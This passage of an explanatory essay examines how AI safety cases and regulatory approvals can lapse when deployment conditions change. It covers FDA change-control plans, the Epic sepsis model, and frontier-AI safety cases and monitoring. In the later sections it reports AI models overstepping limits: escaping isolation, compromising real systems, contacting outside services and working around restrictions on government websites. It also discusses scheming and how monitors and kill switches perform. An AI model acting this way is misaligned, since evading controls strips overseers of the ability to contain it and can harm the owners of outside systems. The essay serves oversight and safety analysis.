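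In August 2025, the FDA reissued the guidance under the same title and now lists this version as final (FDA, 2025). The reissue removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic scheme. The guidance consists of recommendations, but a manufacturer can break the law by departing from its authorised plan.

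More guidance may follow. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### Changes to the model and changes in the patients

A change control plan covers changes in patients only indirectly. FDA suggests data drift as one possible trigger for retraining, and asks how the manufacturer will keep its data relevant as patients and clinical practice change. A good plan can therefore set out how the manufacturer will respond to a new mix of patients. It can also authorise the manufacturer to improve the model for a particular group within the original population, once there is enough data on that group.

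But the plan authorises changes to the device, and a hospital's patients can change while the device stays the same. The authorisation then stays in place, even if the evidence behind it no longer applies. California's rules for driverless cars have a similar gap, since they require a new approval when a company changes its service but not when the roads change. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer has a plan to monitor performance in use and, if not, why it doesn't need one. The FDA also asks about criteria for returning to an earlier version. Doing so would help after a bad update but not after a pandemic, because the earlier version would be used on the same new patients.

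Suppose Epic's model had been an authorised device in 2020, with a plan to retrain it whenever the data drifted. Epic would have needed enough COVID-19 patients with known outcomes to retrain the model, and a separate group to test it, but hospitals had few such patients in the first weeks of the pandemic. Until there were enough, the safest response to many doubtful alerts might still have been to switch them off, and the approach doesn't require a plan to specify when a hospital should do that. A manufacturer could add such a rule, using a safety performance indicator such as the share of patients with alerts.

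Changes in use are easier to classify. Any modification under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA generally expects the device to stay within its indications for use as well. If doctors begin using a device meant for adults on children, the manufacturer can't use the plan to make that an approved use.

### Who can switch a model off?

A doctor can ignore an alert, but usually only the hospital can stop all alerts. At Michigan, the AI committee had the authority to turn them off and did so within weeks. When a model's performance falls, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends responses that include recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing it, depending on the risk. Restricting the model might have helped in 2020 if a hospital could have kept the alerts running only on wards without COVID-19 patients.

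Other hospitals may have nobody clearly responsible, a problem that the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* names in its title. The manufacturer may know how the model works but not that a laboratory has replaced its equipment, and the laboratory may not know that the model depends on its results.

Nationally, FDA can ask a court to stop sales of an illegal device or order its seizure. It can also withdraw a device's approval, or order a recall if the device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. These powers are of little use when a model works well in most hospitals but badly in one, because withdrawing it everywhere could harm more patients than it protected.

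FDA also had no approval to withdraw for Epic's sepsis tool. The tool didn't have to go through FDA review, and no formal system monitored its safety across hospitals, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. His framework would not cover a commercial product like Epic's.

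Michigan's decision therefore applied only to Michigan. Alerts were rising at many of the other hospitals in the 24-hospital study, and each health system had to discover this and decide what to do on its own. A shared register of suspended models, with the reason for each suspension, would have let the others check their own alert counts as soon as the first hospital acted.

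## Do safety cases for general-purpose AI cover changing deployment conditions?

Users choose the tasks for a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can therefore write a label for it comparable to a medical AI's, which can at least name a disease and a kind of patient.

Suppose a housing office uses a model to draft letters to tenants. The office connects it to email in spring and to the payment system in summer, and in autumn staff let it work overnight on its own. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, but a mistake that would have produced a bad draft in March could send money to the wrong tenant by October.

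Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. But developers of modern AI discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and its behaviour varies with the instructions it receives. Neither the housing office nor the model's supplier sees all the conditions the system runs under, because the supplier may update the model without notice and may not know what the office has connected it to. An office could combine 20 optional tools in more than a million ways, so the supplier couldn't test every combination in advance.

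How long a model works on a task can matter too, as running time did for the Patriot battery. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, which was partly why the controls on external access had seemed adequate. This model often kept trying, and in one test it got past those controls and posted its results on a public website.

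OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access, but the replays are weak evidence about failures it hadn't yet seen.

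### What these safety cases assume

A safety case for a general-purpose model typically has preconditions of five kinds. The examples and triggers below are illustrative:

| Precondition | Example | What would make it lapse | Possible trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | The model can't carry out a cyberattack without expert help | Fine-tuning, better tools or many more attempts | Anyone gets a better result than the developer's testers did |
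| Available tools | It can search documents but not run programs | A customer connects a new tool, or an existing tool gains a function | A new connection |
| Access | It runs on a network with no route to the internet | Someone misconfigures the network, or the model finds a gap | Any outside connection |
| Safeguards | Filters block dangerous requests | Users find a way round the filters | More test attacks succeed |
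| Monitoring | Software checks every session, and staff respond to alerts | A new project runs outside the monitoring, or alerts outnumber the staff | An unmonitored session or a backlog of alerts |

A safety case can easily be wrong about how much monitoring covers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every model run that used tools. A safety case that assumed all those runs were monitored would have been wrong from the start. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers.

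The same document contains a good example of a trigger, in which doubt about one precondition led OpenAI to strengthen another protection. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and evaluation.

A safety case can also leave out whole categories of harm. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of *sabotage*, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role, so its argument could remain sound even if a criminal with a stolen account used the same model to do damage.

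### Why an argument from inability expires

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four types of safety argument. One is the *inability argument*, which is that a model is safe because it can't do some dangerous thing. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require showing that the model is well behaved.

The difficulty is that "the model cannot do X" covers every way of using the model. Let C be the set of configurations that users can reach, where a configuration includes the tools, the instructions, any fine-tuning and the number of attempts. Let s(c) be the chance of achieving X with configuration c. If a chance below τ counts as inability, the claim is that

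**the largest s(c), for any c in C, is below τ.**

A new tool adds configurations to C without removing any, since users can leave it switched off. The largest s(c) can therefore rise or stay the same, but it can't fall. Testers can try only some of the configurations, so their best result is a lower bound on what users might achieve. One successful test is enough to show that the model can do X, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out.

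Suppose X takes ten steps and the model completes each with 80% probability, independently of the others (these numbers are invented). The model then completes all ten about 11% of the time. If a better tool raises the probability for each step to 95%, the model completes all ten about 60% of the time. If users keep the old tool but make 20 independent attempts, at least one succeeds about 90% of the time. A developer who had set τ at 20% would have been right about a single attempt with the old tool but wrong about the other two situations, even though the model's weights were the same in all three.

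A similar problem can exist even when every test attempt to achieve X fails. By the 3/n rule, 100 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of 3%, which would produce about 300 successes in 10,000 attempts.

Fine-tuning means training a copy of the model further on chosen examples. The approved file doesn't change, and some methods leave the original weights as they are and add a small set of new ones. A company that runs a model on its own computers can control who fine-tunes it and test the results. If it has published the weights, it can't stop others from fine-tuning them and may never find out that they did.

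The world around a model can also change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that the parts of a dangerous plan that don't involve AI may become easier. A model that can help with only one step of making a weapon might become dangerous once the other steps are easy.

Even a finding that a model can do something may depend on its configuration. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". If the developer removes the tools, the model may be safer, but the safety case then depends on nobody restoring them.

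### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published an inability argument about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who each worked about one day a week for three months. They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", but didn't specify which teams would use the model or for what, or whether the term included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An engineer therefore couldn't have checked whether a new use was inside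 the operating domain covered by the case.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both incidents resulted from access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, without any stealth. Knight Capital's losses fall below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case still shows that access can matter more than stealth.

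The case also had no clear period of validity. Under DeepMind's testing policy, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test is below the dangerous level too. This assumption holds only if the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is larger than the progress made between tests. For example, if new models gain 3 points a month, a 12-point gap lasts four months, or two months if progress doubles.

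The argument requires DeepMind's models to lack certain abilities, but DeepMind is also trying to improve some of them, such as situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the safety case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

### Proposals for dynamic safety cases

Early work on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, focused on the decision to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when developers should update a case after deployment. Dynamic safety cases had existed in other fields since 2015, and researchers soon proposed adapting them for frontier AI. In 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* still left to future work how to use safety performance indicators to update confidence in a claim.

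Lee and colleagues offer a safety case template for models that change after release. Under the template, developers track safety performance indicators and re-examine the affected claims when the model changes. The safety case goes into a register, where oversight bodies can compare versions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* extends the idea to an agent's memory. An agent that retains information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved, even if its weights and tools are the same. The document recommends that developers save checkpoints of the memory so they can restore an earlier one, and that organisations using the agent set thresholds for intervening.

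As an indicator for safeguards, a developer could send the model 1,000 test attacks each week and reopen the safety case if 20 or more succeed. Suppose 1% of these attacks succeeded when the model was approved. If the attacks are independent and nothing has changed, 20 or more will succeed by chance in about 0.3% of weeks. If the true rate has risen to 3%, the weekly test will detect the rise about 98% of the time.

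But this test measures only attacks that the developer already knows. If someone invents a better attack, the weekly result will stay at 1% until the developer adds that attack to the list. This is a bigger problem than the equivalent one for cars because attackers, unlike roadworks, adapt to a system's weaknesses. The developer would also need reports from outside researchers and evidence of real misuse, and one confirmed new attack would be enough to trigger a review.

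OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers models the company has released and some internal uses. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its reports on these models at least every six months and revises them after further training or riskier integrations. The revisions prompted by these events matter more than the scheduled reviews, since OpenAI twice paused major training within a few months in 2026.

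### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out how the company controls its most capable models. It has introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The review evaluates both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026):

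| Stage | Conditions | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' own tasks and systems | The model's own behaviour, filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI sensibly asks for new evidence before giving a model access to the company's source code, because a model that is acceptable in an isolated research environment can be unacceptable with that access. Like California's rules for driverless cars, however, these reviews depend on the company deciding to make the change, so they wouldn't detect an isolated environment that had accidentally gained an internet connection.

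OpenAI also grants the permission itself. An internal safety group can check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes how OpenAI began giving outside assessors access in November 2026 to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors can supply independent evidence but have no regulatory power to withdraw permission.

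OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It recommends that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. This would extend safety cases to training, when the model is still changing.

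### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI had already tightened its controls after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model working on a training task gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, OpenAI had said that after its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert was in that category, the response took about five times as long as that limit.

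OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers. It has also built a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop can be delayed because each job briefly stores its permission to run before checking again, like a car with a short-lived permit. If the central system itself fails, output from frontier research jobs stops too. This hard fail is easier to accept than one on a road, where a stopped car can block traffic.

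A faster switch would have saved little time in September, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so the main remaining delay is the time it takes to detect the connection. Even short delays can matter in research, where OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, since that many agents could do a combined 97 hours of work in 35 seconds.

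### Isolation and permission at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, but this assumption of isolation was false from the start.

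Giving the model accurate information might not have been enough. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, its model Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. The incident thus involved both a false precondition and a failure in the model's behaviour. Anthropic noted that its models had kept to the exercises they were given and sometimes tried to stop. It considered such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

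Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes a different kind of lapse, in which Claude could reach real websites but took unintended actions there without permission. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies, and in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but the report shows that Claude also exceeded its authority outside cyberattack exercises.

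Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Software therefore checks isolation during the test, so staff don't have to assume the system is isolated because it was configured to be.

After the October findings, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This simpler boundary is easier to enforce, as with California's ban on freeway driving. But testing without the internet is less like ordinary use, so it provides weaker evidence of how the model will behave after release. Developers can reduce this problem by first releasing a model to a small, closely monitored group, but that group faces some of the risk that a test with internet access would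 have revealed.

### Borrowed form or real improvement?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI developers have borrowed the name and appearance of safety cases without most of the method. In other industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until they retire the system. Frontier AI developers mostly wait until a model is finished, then argue that testers found nothing dangerous enough to prevent its release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, and tests are only part of the evidence. Unless AI developers adopt these methods, they can't cite the record of aviation or nuclear power to justify their safety cases.

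Feakins and colleagues think AI developers could adopt much more of the traditional method, for example by removing dangerous material from training data and recording how each decision reduced a hazard. Lee and colleagues are more doubtful that traditional reasoning is enough, because developers can't specify a model's abilities in advance. Both may be right, since a developer can record why it filtered the training data but still has to test whether the filtering worked, and the result will hold only for the configurations it tested.

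There is also a good case for publishing imperfect arguments. The DeepMind reviewers praised the company for being unusually open about its argument, evidence and some possible objections. They could identify the undefined environment and the doubtful assumption about stealth because DeepMind had written its argument down. A company that published only test scores would have the same gaps, but outsiders would find them harder to see. Feakins and colleagues also credit this work with offering a valuable way to think about deployment risks.

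That benefit depends on how the company uses the document. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide whether to deploy the model or had written it only as research. If it was only research, a failed precondition might not have led anyone to restrict the model.

Developers could make the domain more manageable by arguing that a specific configuration is safe, rather than the model in general. For the housing office, the claim might cover one version of the model that drafts letters, can read tenancy records and can't send anything without a member of staff. Connecting the model to the payment system would automatically end the claim, so the office would need a new argument before doing so. This would be slower than letting customers connect whatever they like, and it wouldn't address published weights, but an inspector could check most of the conditions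 in an afternoon.
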